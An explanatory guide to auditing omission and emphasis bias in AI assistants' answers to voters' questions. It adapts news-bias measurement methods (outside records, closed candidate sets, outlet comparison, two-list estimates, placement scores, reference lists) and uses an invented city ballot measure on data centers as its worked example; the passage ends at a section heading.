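# How to measure what AI assistants leave out and what they stress in private conversations

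## What omission and emphasis bias are, and what a front page makes visible

An AI assistant is a chatbot made up of a language model and the instructions, web search and memory that its provider has added. People now bring assistants many of the questions they once took to a newspaper or a search engine, and an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still give a lopsided picture. Suppose a city is about to vote on a ballot measure restricting data centers, the large computer halls that run AI and other internet services. Two residents ask an assistant what the measure would do, and both get factually accurate answers. One answer covers the limits on new construction, the tax revenue the city might forgo, the building jobs at stake and the expected effect on household electricity bills. The other covers the first three but never mentions electricity bills.

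The city is invented, but many real places have held similar votes. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 US states on November 3, 2026, all of which would restrict data center construction in some way. Electricity bills mattered in those campaigns. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organizer in northern Florida says that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he talked to voters.

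Voters do ask assistants such questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people who asked AI to research their ballot and help them choose a candidate. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. A smaller share use them for elections. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered voters did.

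### Omission, emphasis and the older categories of news bias

Omission bias is a systematic tendency to leave out relevant facts, sources or views of one kind more than another. (Psychologists use the same term for an unrelated preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action.) Emphasis bias is a systematic tendency to give some of the included material more space, earlier placement or firmer wording.

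Suppose ten facts bear on the city's measure to restrict data centers. Supporters mainly stress five of them, including the effect on electricity bills, and opponents mainly stress the other five. A short answer with two facts from each side leaves out six but doesn't favor either side. An assistant has an omission bias if its answers regularly include four of the opponents' facts and only one of the supporters'. It has an emphasis bias if its answers regularly include all ten facts but open with three paragraphs on lost tax revenue and close with a line about how "some residents worry" over bills, even though the utility has published a forecast.

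OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists "asymmetric coverage" among five forms of political bias. A response has this bias if it stresses one perspective or omits others where several legitimate ones exist. The paper notes that bias can appear even when the individual facts are correct. Its definition makes a sensible exception for users who want only one side, so a campaign volunteer who asks for the best arguments against the measure and gets just those has not encountered omission bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. But that total includes responses about recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor guide to how often answers to voters' questions are biased. The evaluation also left out web search, which an answer about a local ballot measure would mostly depend on.

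A text can leave out a lot without containing an error. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite 12 news articles for five audiences, including young people, older radio listeners and specialists. None of the omissions in the 480 versions changed an article's main idea. Yet the versions kept, on average, only 71% to 80% of the points that the researchers, with a journalist's help, had marked as essential, depending on the model. The German and English versions were limited to 120 to 180 words, which forced some cuts, but no article had more than four essential points. In a German report on turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, one model omitted the fact that safety requirements would stay in force from its version for young readers, but included it in its version for people with intermediate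 German.

Scholars of journalism usually divide news bias into three types. D'Alessio and Allen (2000), who pooled 59 quantitative studies of US presidential campaigns since 1948, distinguished gatekeeping bias, a preference for stories from one party; coverage bias, an imbalance in how much coverage each party gets; and statement bias, a slant in how favorable that coverage is. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) gives article length and television airtime as typical measures of the amount of coverage. These terms are not standardized. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of the field, calls the choice of stories "selection bias" and uses "omission bias" for words that a writer leaves out of a sentence. Statisticians also use "selection bias" for a distorted sample, so "story selection" is the safer name for the choice of which events or facts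 to report.

The three categories also apply to assistants, with some changes. Unlike a newspaper, an assistant mostly leaves the choice of topic to the user. It still selects the facts within that topic, so gatekeeping becomes omission inside an answer. Coverage bias becomes emphasis bias, almost unchanged. Statement bias overlaps with emphasis bias when it involves wording, as when an answer presents one side's forecast as a finding and the other side's as a worry.

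D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers as an industry, and only small and probably insubstantial amounts in television network news. Individual papers could still lean in opposite directions and average out to near zero. Even so, the finding is a reason to be cautious about strong impressions of bias that nobody has checked by counting.

A deeper difficulty is that no account is complete. The essay *News as selection bias* argues that strictly unbiased news would be a random sample of the world's events, which would be data rather than news. Every outlet selects events, and then selects features of those events. On this view, people who call the news biased are comparing one principle of selection with another that they think journalists should follow. A 200-word answer about a ballot measure also has to leave most things out. Anyone who alleges omission bias therefore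 needs to explain what the answer should have included.

### What a front page lets a researcher see

Researchers can see a newspaper's whole selection of stories. A printed front page has five properties that let them study how stories are selected and placed, and an AI assistant's answer has only some of them.

| Property of a front page | What it allows | An assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can look up the page and check a claim about it | Normally only the user sees it, and the provider if it keeps a copy |
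| Dated | Researchers can compare the page with what editors could have known that day | The conversation has a date, but the provider may have changed the model since the last one |
| Archived | Others can repeat the count, or extend it back over decades | No library collects it, and some conversations leave no record at all |
| Ranked | Position and size show what the editors judged most important | Order and length remain visible within one answer, but nothing ranks one answer against another |
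| The same for every reader | One copy stands for the whole print run | Two people with the same question can get different answers |

News websites have already lost some of this visibility, because they change by the hour and some tailor pages to the reader. But readers can still compare published articles. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) and Mahoney's article covered the same votes within a day of each other. Fox Business's summary of Betz's article lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. The summary of Mahoney's article by Capital B, a newsroom serving Black communities, lists utility costs, pollution and a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. Anyone can compare the two summaries, see that both list power costs but only one lists pollution, and argue about whether that matters.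 Nobody can do this with two voters' chats unless the voters or the provider share them.

### How an assistant composes an answer

An assistant's language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and further training pushes it toward answers that people rate highly. Training gives the model facts, along with tendencies to raise certain points about a subject in a certain order and tone. Training ends at some date, though, and a city measure drafted last summer may well be too recent to be included.

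The provider places its own instructions before the user's question, and the user normally does not see them. These instructions can set how long answers are, what tone they take, and how they treat political subjects. An instruction to be brief will make the assistant leave out facts without favoring one side.

When a question concerns a recent local matter, most of the content of an assistant's answer comes from web search. The assistant turns the question into search terms, opens some of the pages it finds and writes from them. A fact can drop out at each step. The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had published how much groundwater the Böklunder plant in Germany may extract each year, and until when. Yu and colleagues asked three assistants for this information. Two could not find the figures and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly when given the article's web address,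 so the information had been lost before the assistants began writing. In another case, the assistants found the right study of deaths in a heat wave, but none reported the estimate the question asked for, which was in the study's supplement. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often such losses happen. The losses are hard to notice because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a reader can still click on a page far down a list of search results but sees no trace of a source the assistant never selected.

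The user also shapes the answer, partly through the wording of the question. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's political stance changes with the opinion or identity a user discloses. Memory, the notes an assistant keeps from earlier conversations, can have a similar effect even when the user discloses neither in the current conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's responses differ with a user's inferred politics, says that memory is on by default and cites research showing that users do not understand how it works.

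Hagar measured how a line or two of memory about a user changes which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. Each question always came with the same ten search results, while the memory varied. A note that the user likes to read a certain publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user identifies as a Republican moved the first three citations to the right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The matching note for a Democrat had a smaller effect in the other direction, which could have been chance, and a note about a houseplant had no detectable effect. Hagar ran the models in research software instead of the companies' own products and counted sources, not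 facts, so the numbers do not transfer directly to what a ChatGPT user reads. But if memory works at all similarly in ChatGPT, two users could get different selections from identical search results.

Location can also matter, since the local paper may come up only in searches made from inside the city. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so Hagar's software records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports.

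### Why one answer cannot prove bias

Even with all of this held constant, the same question can lead to different answers, because a model normally picks each fragment of text at random from weighted possibilities. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, cites evidence that some variation persists even at the setting that should remove this randomness, due to rounding in the arithmetic and the way computers process requests in batches.

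Search also makes repeated answers vary, possibly more than the writing does. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, an assistant that draws on discussions on the website Reddit. All three runs returned identical sources for 27.2% of the questions taken from large communities and 11.6% of those from small ones. When two runs found identical sources, the text was nearly identical in about 90% of cases for large communities and 75% for small ones. When the sources differed, the text was almost never nearly identical. Most of the variation therefore came from the search. A service that searches a single website may not represent assistants that search the whole web, but if thinly discussed subjects are less stable there too, repeated answers will disagree on topics such as a city ballot measure.

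If the assistant mentions electricity bills in 80% of its answers, whoever asks, the probability that exactly one of the two residents reads about bills is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Nearly a third of such pairs would therefore show this difference without any bias toward anyone. If the resident who missed the fact opposed the measure, screenshots of the two chats would look like strong evidence of tailoring, but they would be very weak evidence.

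The unit of evidence is a pattern over many answers. The share of answers that contain a given fact is called its inclusion rate, and the difference between two such shares is called an inclusion gap. If people all ask the same question, and the fact appears in 80 of 100 answers to those the assistant has on record as supporters but in 50 of 100 answers to those it has on record as opponents, the inclusion gap is 30 points. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a difference that large, but an auditor still could not tell from it whether training, search or memory was the cause.

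To look for such a pattern in answers about the ballot measure, an auditor has six things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Fix the reference list, meaning the facts, sources or views that an answer could relevantly have contained. Here it is the ten facts. The list has to exist before anyone scores the answers, or the auditor could build it out of whatever happens to be missing.
2. Settle how to score an answer: which of the ten facts it contains, where they come and how firmly it states them.
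3. Obtain answers, either by sending questions from test accounts or by finding real conversations.
4. Estimate the inclusion rates and gaps for the people whom the sample is supposed to represent, with a margin of error.
5. Protect the privacy of everyone whose conversations enter the count, if possible without anyone reading them.
6. Secure access to what only the provider holds, such as usage data and the record of what the assistant searched for. This comes last because the auditor needs to know what the count requires before asking a company for it, or asking a regulator to compel it.

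## How researchers measure story selection, omission and placement in news

To tell whether a front page is biased or fairly reflects a week of bad news, researchers need to know which stories the editors could have run but didn't. The front page shows only the stories that ran. *Going beyond Fair and Balanced*, a Scientific American article on the work of political scientist Tim Groeling of the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this the problem of the "unobserved population".

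From 1989 the Center for Media and Public Affairs, a research group, scored every sentence of every presidential story on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC. During the first three years of both the George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton presidencies, favorable coverage outweighed unfavorable coverage in only 3 of 24 quarters. Groeling and Kernell (1998), in *Is Network News Coverage of the President Biased?*, argued that such a count cannot establish bias. They objected partly to the scoring, because a report that the president is standing by an embattled nominee looks like firmness to supporters and stubbornness to critics. But even perfect scoring would not rule out the possibility that the networks had mostly bad news to choose from.

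Researchers account for the stories that outlets didn't run in three main ways. They compare coverage with an outside record of what happened, look for cases where they can see every candidate story, or compare outlets with one another. They also score placement, which requires only the stories that ran.

### Comparing coverage with an outside record

Unemployment suits the first approach because statisticians publish the rate every month, whether or not it makes a good story. In *The Gatekeeping Function* (2012), political communication researcher Stuart Soroka treated the real figures and the news about them as distributions and looked for the function that turns one into the other. Gatekeeping is the process by which journalists let some information through and hold the rest back. David Manning White's classic 1950 study followed the choices of a single editor, but a story normally passes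 many people, and Soroka's function describes their combined effect. In *Linking event archives to news* (2021), Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues consider it practically impossible to study every person involved.

A simple way to write such a function is as a ratio of the two distributions:

g(x) = n(x) / w(x)

Here x is a kind of development, such as a rise in unemployment, n(x) is its share of the news and w(x) is its share of actual developments. If coverage matched events exactly, g would be 1 for every x. Suppose unemployment rises in 30% of months, falls in 30% and barely moves in 40%. If 45% of news reports concern rises, 15% concern falls and 40% concern months with little change, then g is 1.5 for rises, 0.5 for falls and 1 for months with little change, so a rise is three times as likely as a fall to become news.

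The ratio gives only relative chances. With at most one report a month, the same values of g would fit a newspaper that reports on 20% of months and one that reports on 2%. Dividing one distribution by the other also requires both to be on the same scale. Soroka compared the monthly unemployment rate with the monthly tone of employment news, measured from negative to positive, and there is no natural rule for how negative an article about 6% unemployment should be.

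This may be one reason why researchers disagree about the results. Soroka and Wlezien (2026), in *Negativity and Misinformation*, combined unemployment data with more than 20 years of transcripts from six US broadcasters. They suggest that a preference for negative news explains a substantial part of the inaccuracy in coverage of many subjects. But Langton (2023), in *No negativity bias in economic news coverage, Federal Reserve research finds*, reports that a study of three major US newspapers found no significant negative bias in how they covered good and bad unemployment data. Unemployment tends to jump in a recession and fall slowly afterwards, so a newspaper that responded only to the size of each change would print a lot of bad news at once and spread the good news out over time. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the researcher compares the news with the level of unemployment,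 the monthly change or the gap between the figure and what people expected.

Lamberson and Soroka (2024) argue in *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News* that people and news media give priority to information that is far from what they expect, and that negative information is often further away. If so, the preference for bad news should change as expectations change, and a gatekeeping function estimated during an economic boom may not describe the same newsroom during a slump.

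Welbers and colleagues applied Soroka's idea to individual events. Their input was a list of things that happened and their output was the part of the list that got into the news. They matched 112,091 events in the Global Terrorism Database, a standard archive of attacks, to 446,612 articles on violent events in *The Guardian* from 2006 to 2018. With that many records nobody can do the matching by hand, so their program worked in steps:

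1. It turned each database entry, and the first 200 words of each article, into a list of terms.
2. It gave rare terms more weight than common ones, and added combinations of terms. "London" and "bomb" each appear in many articles, but the pair is much more informative.
3. It added up the weights of the terms that an event and an article shared.
4. It counted the pair as a match if the total passed a threshold and the article appeared within seven days after the attack.

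The threshold is difficult to set. Welbers and colleagues used the fact that an article published before an attack cannot be about it, so any such match must be false. They counted these matches to estimate how many false matches there were among later articles, without having to read them. They then chose the threshold with the best estimated balance between false matches and missed ones, which was close to the best threshold for a sample of 500 articles that an expert had checked.

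Even so, only 57% of the program's matches in that sample were correct, and 64% in a separate check of 100 matches. A false match makes it look as if the newspaper covered an attack it ignored. The errors probably matter less when researchers measure only whether an attack got any coverage, since one correct match is enough, but Welbers and colleagues could not confirm this with their data.

In absolute numbers, Iraq and Afghanistan had by far the most matches between attacks and articles. Per attack, *The Guardian* published much more about France, Norway, the United States, Australia and Britain. Norway's figure needs caution because the country had very few fatal attacks and the 2011 massacre of 77 people dominated the news. Welbers and colleagues also point out that such comparisons can show which kinds of events get coverage, but can't directly show why.

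An outside record of events is useful only if it is compiled independently of news coverage. The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) offers ready-made links between events and articles, but its compilers build it from news articles, so it cannot include an event that no outlet reported.

Police files on protests don't have that defect. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005) reviewed a long series of studies on which protests get into newspapers, many of which used police and other government records as the comparison. The most consistent finding is that newspapers are more likely to report large or otherwise intense events, such as those with violence, arrests or property damage. They are also more likely to report protests that involve conflict with counterdemonstrators or have a sponsoring organization. Distance can matter too. One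 study found that *The New York Times* was thirty times more likely to report events in New York City than events elsewhere. In Washington, D.C., the size of a demonstration was the best predictor of coverage, followed by whether the media were already paying attention to the issue.

None of these factors is political bias in the ordinary sense, but they can produce a political slant. If one side in a dispute holds large rallies and the other holds small meetings, an editor who cares only about crowd size will mostly cover the first side.

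Ortiz and colleagues doubt that researchers can correct for such patterns. A correction would have to give more weight to the kinds of events that newspapers tend to miss, but those differ between newspapers, periods and places. Adding a second newspaper doesn't reliably help either, and in some circumstances adding *The Washington Post* to the *Times* made the data less accurate. An earlier review was less critical, concluding that newspaper data are largely sound if researchers use them with caution. The two reviews disagree about whether newspapers can substitute for a record of events, but neither treats them as a random sample.

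### Finding a closed set of candidate stories

Groeling and Kernell studied a narrower set of stories, the networks' own polls of presidential approval, because every candidate story of this kind leaves a record. A public archive keeps the results of the polls a network pays for, and transcripts show whether the evening news mentioned them. A rise in approval is good news for the president and a fall is bad news, which removes most disagreement about how to score the stories.

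From 1990 through 1995, CBS broadcast 32 of the 106 such polls it took, ABC 20 of 71, and NBC 43 of 64. Groeling and Kernell treated each of the roughly 2,190 days as a separate decision to report or not, and allowed for the age of the poll, elections and international crises. They compared three possibilities. If editors reported polls as a matter of routine, the change in approval would make no difference to whether a poll aired. If they wanted news of any kind, large rises and large falls would be equally likely to air. If they preferred bad news, falls would air more often than rises of the same size.

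CBS and NBC favored bad news when the change in the polls was small and good news when it was large. By the study's estimates, the odds that CBS would report a poll on a given day were about four times as high after a two-point fall as after a two-point rise, and at NBC they were a little over twice as high. The difference disappeared at about eight points and reversed for larger changes. After a 20-point rise, the odds of a report were more than ten times as high at CBS as after a 20-point fall, and more than five times as high at NBC. Most changes were small, so the preference for bad news applied most of the time. ABC reported falls more readily than rises across the whole range, but showed little interest in the polls either way. Groeling and Kernell concluded that there was some bias against presidents, but not enough to support the charges that presidents sometimes make.

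They also checked when the networks chose to commission polls. A network that polls mainly when it expects bad results will have mostly bad results to report, so even a complete set of its polls can reflect an earlier selection. NBC was somewhat more likely to commission a poll when approval seemed to be falling. CBS responded about equally to rises and falls, and ABC hardly responded to either.

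To distinguish a preference for bad news from a preference for one party, a researcher needs to compare coverage of presidents from both parties. Groeling and Kernell found no significant partisan difference between coverage of George H. W. Bush and Clinton. Groeling later repeated the study with polls from January 1997 to February 2008 and added Fox News. According to Scientific American, CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in approval than a similar rise for Clinton, but 33% more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special Report* was 67% less likely to report a rise than a drop for Clinton, but 36% more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush. ABC and NBC leaned the same way as CBS. The strength of the evidence varied between networks, and Fox's lean was statistically significant in the most controlled of Groeling's three models.

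Researchers have also used news agency stories and opinion polls as closed sets. *Fair and Balanced?*, a paper on quantifying media bias, mentions a 2008 study by Matthew Baum and Groeling that tracked which Reuters and Associated Press stories other outlets published. *News as selection bias* found that polls showing larger changes were more likely to be reported, and that journalists then presented those changes as real even when they were within the margin of error.

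This precise method produces a narrow result. Groeling and Kernell accepted that their findings might not generalize, and how a network covers approval polls is weak evidence of how it covers immigration. The design can still be applied to assistants. Hagar gave six models the same closed set of ten search results and counted which ones they cited.

### Comparing outlets with each other

Most subjects have no official record or complete list of candidate stories, so researchers use what other outlets reported as evidence of what an outlet could have reported.

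In *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues (2023) studied how Italian news outlets selected and presented vaccine stories. They collected about 350,000 pieces of content that nearly all Italian news outlets had published on social media from 2016 to 2021. They treated every vaccine-related event that at least one outlet had covered as a candidate story. They classified the events by whether they helped or harmed vaccination efforts, and separately classified the articles as presenting vaccines favorably, unfavorably or neutrally. For example, the discovery of a highly effective vaccine is a positive event, and a newly reported side effect is an adverse one, even if an article describes it calmly.

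Outlets that fact-checking organizations had rated as questionable strongly favored adverse events. Most reliable outlets were roughly balanced, with a slight preference for positive events, but a small group of strongly pro-science reliable outlets heavily favored positive events and reported few adverse ones. The fact-checkers' ratings matched how outlets presented events much more closely than which events they chose. A reader who relies on such ratings could therefore pick an outlet that describes each event fairly but leaves out most events of one kind. Galeazzi and colleagues state that they measured differences between outlets, not the full set of events.

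A convenient way to organize such comparisons is a matrix with a row for each outlet and a column for each event. Here is an invented one for the campaign over the city's data center measure:

| | Council hearing | Utility's forecast of higher bills | Union rally for construction jobs | Estimate of lost tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily paper | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| TV station | Covered | – | Covered | Covered |
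| Radio station | Covered | – | Covered | Covered |
| Weekly paper | Covered | Covered | – | – |

The weekly covered only two of the four events, perhaps just because it is small. But its size doesn't explain why it reported the forecast, which only one other outlet covered, and skipped the rally and the tax estimate, which all the others covered. One such pattern could easily be chance, but probably not if the same preference shows up across hundreds of events.

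Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer built a matrix of this kind in 2018 from GDELT's records. *Omission of Information*, by Ehrhardt, Spinde and colleagues, reports that the three modeled the choice between pairs of events and inferred an underlying structure of preferences from it. Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest that the columns could hold sources or pieces of information instead of events. The matrix would then suit an AI assistant, with answers as rows and items from a reference list as columns.

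Ehrhardt and colleagues used a simpler method to try to detect omission inside articles. They took 76,221 articles that nine US outlets published in 2011 and chose one reference entity, a name or term that outlets with different politics would probably cover differently. They listed the nine entities that appeared most often alongside the reference entity in each outlet's articles, then tested whether the pattern differed between each pair of outlets. They assumed that outlets with similar politics would mention and leave out similar things.

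The method was 62.5% accurate at classifying whether two outlets belonged to the same political group. This is a weak result because the nine outlets formed three equal groups (liberal, center and conservative), so 27 of the 36 pairs crossed groups, and a rule that always answered "different groups" would be right 75% of the time. The method did better than such a rule would on a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of pair. Ehrhardt and colleagues present it as a first step and a baseline for others to beat. Another limitation is that the method looks for political slant, which can differ between outlets for reasons other than omission.

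Researchers can now use language models to compare outlets fact by fact. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects articles from 21 major publishers every day and groups those about the same event. Within each group, the system takes the sentences that a model has labeled as factual and clusters those with nearly the same meaning. Researchers can use the resulting list of facts to see which publishers included each one.

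Haider and colleagues do not give publishers a bias score. They argue that measuring bias directly would require an unbiased reference point, which is usually unavailable. They also do not draw a firm line between choosing a story and framing it. For example, an article on the economy that stresses inflation and omits rising employment could count as either.

Their system treats the most widely repeated facts as the most important ones. That is reasonable for a summary of the day's news, but a fact that only one publisher found gets little attention, and a fact that every publisher left out does not appear at all. Every comparison between outlets has the same limit. It can show that the weekly paper differs from the others, but not that all four outlets missed the same thing.

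### Estimating what nobody reported

A partial remedy is a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch roughly equals the share of the whole population they caught the first time.

Two news outlets can play the part of the two catches. Suppose the daily paper reports 60 events during the ballot campaign, the radio station reports 50, and 30 events are on both lists. The paper has reported 30 of the station's 50 events, or 60%. If the station's list is a fair sample, the paper has also caught about 60% of everything that happened, so its 60 events imply a total of

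60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the two outlets reported 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different events, which leaves about 20 that neither of them reported.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, and news outlets' lists rarely are. Suppose that 100 events took place, but the radio station took ten of its stories from the daily paper instead of finding ten of its own. Its list still has 50 events, but 40 of them are now also on the paper's list, so the estimate becomes 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The two outlets reported 70 different events between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only 5, when they missed 30. Copying increases the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimate. If the station copied everything from the paper, the estimate would be 60, the number of events on the paper's list, which would imply that the paper had missed nothing.

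Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner (2014), in *Measuring the Media Agenda*, explain why news outlets cover the same stories. Reporters on the same beat often know each other well, sometimes sit at adjacent desks, and use the same press releases, briefings and daily list of events from the Associated Press. Smaller outlets follow the wire services and major papers because gathering news is expensive. Even when outlets don't copy each other, their journalists share ideas about what is newsworthy, so they all cover the biggest events and miss the small ones. This also makes the estimate too low.

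The two lists may be closer to independent on minor subjects than on major ones. Atkinson and colleagues compared how much coverage 12 outlets gave to 90 topics over as much as 30 years. Coverage rose and fell together across outlets on topics that attracted heavy attention or sudden spikes of it, but it differed more from outlet to outlet on quieter subjects, such as school prayer and food safety. The researchers counted articles and did not match individual events, so their finding is only indirect evidence about the two-list estimate.

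Other errors push the estimate up instead. If the researcher's matching program misses 6 of the 30 shared events, the estimate rises to 60 × 50 / 24 = 125. The estimate also rises when two outlets have very different audiences, because they share fewer events than chance would predict. But copying and shared news values are so common that it is usually safest to treat a two-list estimate for news as a minimum.

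### Scoring placement

A newspaper that omits nothing can still give some stories far less prominence than others. Haider and colleagues note that *The New York Times* ran ten front-page articles on Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election. The server was arguably a proper subject for the paper, so the dispute is about how much space and prominence it deserved.

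Placement scores measure prominence. Richard Budd's 1964 attention score adds up points for features of a newspaper article, such as a wide headline, a position above the fold and length. Such a score can reveal a bias that a count of stories would miss. Suppose a paper runs five articles that help supporters of the data center measure and five that help opponents. The count is even, but if the articles that help supporters average four points and the others average two, the paper has given supporters twice the prominence.

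Any such score depends on its weights. Giving one point for a wide headline and one for a place above the fold treats the two as equally important, and different weights could change which side comes out ahead. A careful researcher will therefore report whether the result holds under other reasonable weights, or publish the features separately.

The Media Bias Detector measures placement on news websites, which have no fold, by taking a snapshot of each publisher's homepage five times a day. It ranks articles by their distance from the top, the size of the headline, and the presence and size of images. It collects the 30 most prominent articles but labels only the top 20 to save money. It can miss a story that leads the page for an hour between snapshots, but five snapshots a day still give a far better record than one.

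### What each method assumes

All of these methods assume that the outlet's output is public and the same for everyone. Individual methods make further assumptions, some of which fit an assistant better than others.

| Method | What it assumes | Whether that holds for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an outside record | Someone compiled a fairly complete record without relying on the outlets under study | Sometimes. The text of the ballot measure and the utility's forecast exist whatever an assistant answers, but many questions have no such record |
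| Closed set of candidates | The researcher can see every candidate and which ones the outlet used | Only for web search, and only with a record of the pages the assistant received. Nobody can list everything a model learned in training |
| Comparison between outlets | The outlets could all have reported the same events, and at least one of them did | Partly. An auditor can put one question to several assistants, or compare them with a service such as Google News, but will not see a fact that all of them omit |
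| Two-list estimate | The two lists are independent, each event has a similar chance of appearing, and the matching is accurate | Rarely. Assistants learn from much of the same text and may find the same web pages, so the estimate will probably be too low |
| Placement score | Position and size reflect a choice about importance, and every reader sees the same page | Partly. Order and length are visible in each answer, but they can change when someone repeats the question, so one answer is not enough |

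## Deciding what an answer should contain and scoring what it leaves out

An auditor who complains that an answer about the ballot measure left out electricity bills has to explain why bills belonged in it. The reference list gives that explanation in advance. For the city's measure, the ten facts might be these:

| Fact | Who mainly stresses it | Where anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The utility forecasts higher household electricity bills if the planned data centers open | Supporters | The utility's published forecast |
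| The centers would use as much water as several thousand homes | Supporters | Water permit application |
| Their backup generators burn diesel | Supporters | Air permit application |
| Two of the planned sites border homes | Supporters | Zoning map |
| The centers would need few permanent staff | Supporters | The developer's own application |
| The city would forgo tax revenue | Opponents | The city finance office's estimate |
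| Construction would employ several hundred people for two years | Opponents | Agreement with the building unions |
| The developer has offered to pay for a new substation | Opponents | Draft agreement with the city |
| Data centers could still go up just outside the city limits | Opponents | Text of the measure |
| Companies that already hold permits might sue the city | Opponents | The city attorney's memo |

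Each item is a single claim that an answer either contains or lacks. "Data centers strain the city" would be too vague to score, and "the centers would raise bills and use a lot of water" would be two items. The first item is about the utility's forecast, which anyone can check, because nobody yet knows how bills will change. The list leaves out what the ballot measure would do, since both campaigns describe that similarly.

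An even split between the two sides is fine for an example, but a real list shouldn't aim for one. If careful research turned up seven facts that help supporters and three that help opponents, the list should include all ten. Judged against that list, an answer with about twice as many facts for supporters as for opponents would not be lopsided.

### Where the facts come from

For a ballot measure, official documents are the best place to start because they are dated and anyone can look them up. But the offices that write them have their own interests and habits. A finance office may estimate lost tax revenue to the dollar while no office studies noise, so a list built only from official documents would favor the side whose concerns the city measures.

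News coverage can fill some of these gaps, particularly if it comes from outlets with opposing politics. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) judges how important a statement is by whether other stories about the same event include it, and classifies outlets' politics only where three rating services agree. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) compares stakeholders instead of statements, and defines an omission as an article containing nothing about a stakeholder that appears in other articles. For the ballot measure, this definition would flag an answer that never mentions the building unions.

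A fact that both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets report is hard to dismiss as a talking point. But requiring both to report a fact would remove the facts most at risk of omission, because a fact that hurts one side may appear only in outlets that favor the other. *All Things Considered* (2023) compares articles across the political spectrum to find events that outlets select for partisan reasons. An auditor can keep a fact that only one side reports on the list if a document confirms it.

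An answer should also be scored only against information that was available when it was given. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, look for what a news item left out only in reports from the days before it appeared, for example the previous three. A forecast that the utility published on Thursday therefore can't count as an omission from Tuesday's answer.

Documents and headlines don't settle whether a fact matters to a voter's decision, but a panel of specialists in energy prices or city finance can help. It is probably better to ask them to rate facts that an answer might include than to write a model answer, because experts can leave out facts too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written notes of medical consultations, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations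 and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

Ratings of importance need written rules. Without such rules, two language models grading the importance of the same medical details agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, though that test also used different models and more details.

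The pages that an assistant retrieved but didn't use are the nearest equivalent to the networks' own polls, which gave researchers a closed set of candidate stories. If the utility's forecast was among those pages and the answer doesn't mention bills, the assistant had the fact and left it out. To list these pages, the auditor needs the retrieval trace, which records what the assistant searched for, which pages it received and which it cited. Even then, the list can't include anything the search missed. Retrieved pages may also be wrong. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) score answers against a collection of source texts and warn that a model would be unfairly penalized for leaving out any misinformation in the collection.

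Answers by other assistants are the easiest source to obtain. An auditor can get them for any question, and they show how much fits into an answer of normal length. But assistants tend to omit the same things. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this for viewpoints in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of 60 questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well answers by eight models represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members on average felt at least mostly represented. Individual models covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints. All eight together covered only 69%, so a list drawn from their answers would have missed nearly a third of the viewpoints by this standard.

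None of the five sources is good enough alone. A sensible auditor will collect candidate items from all of them, merge duplicates, remove any that the documents contradict, and then date and freeze the list before reading any answers.

### The dispute over a neutral baseline

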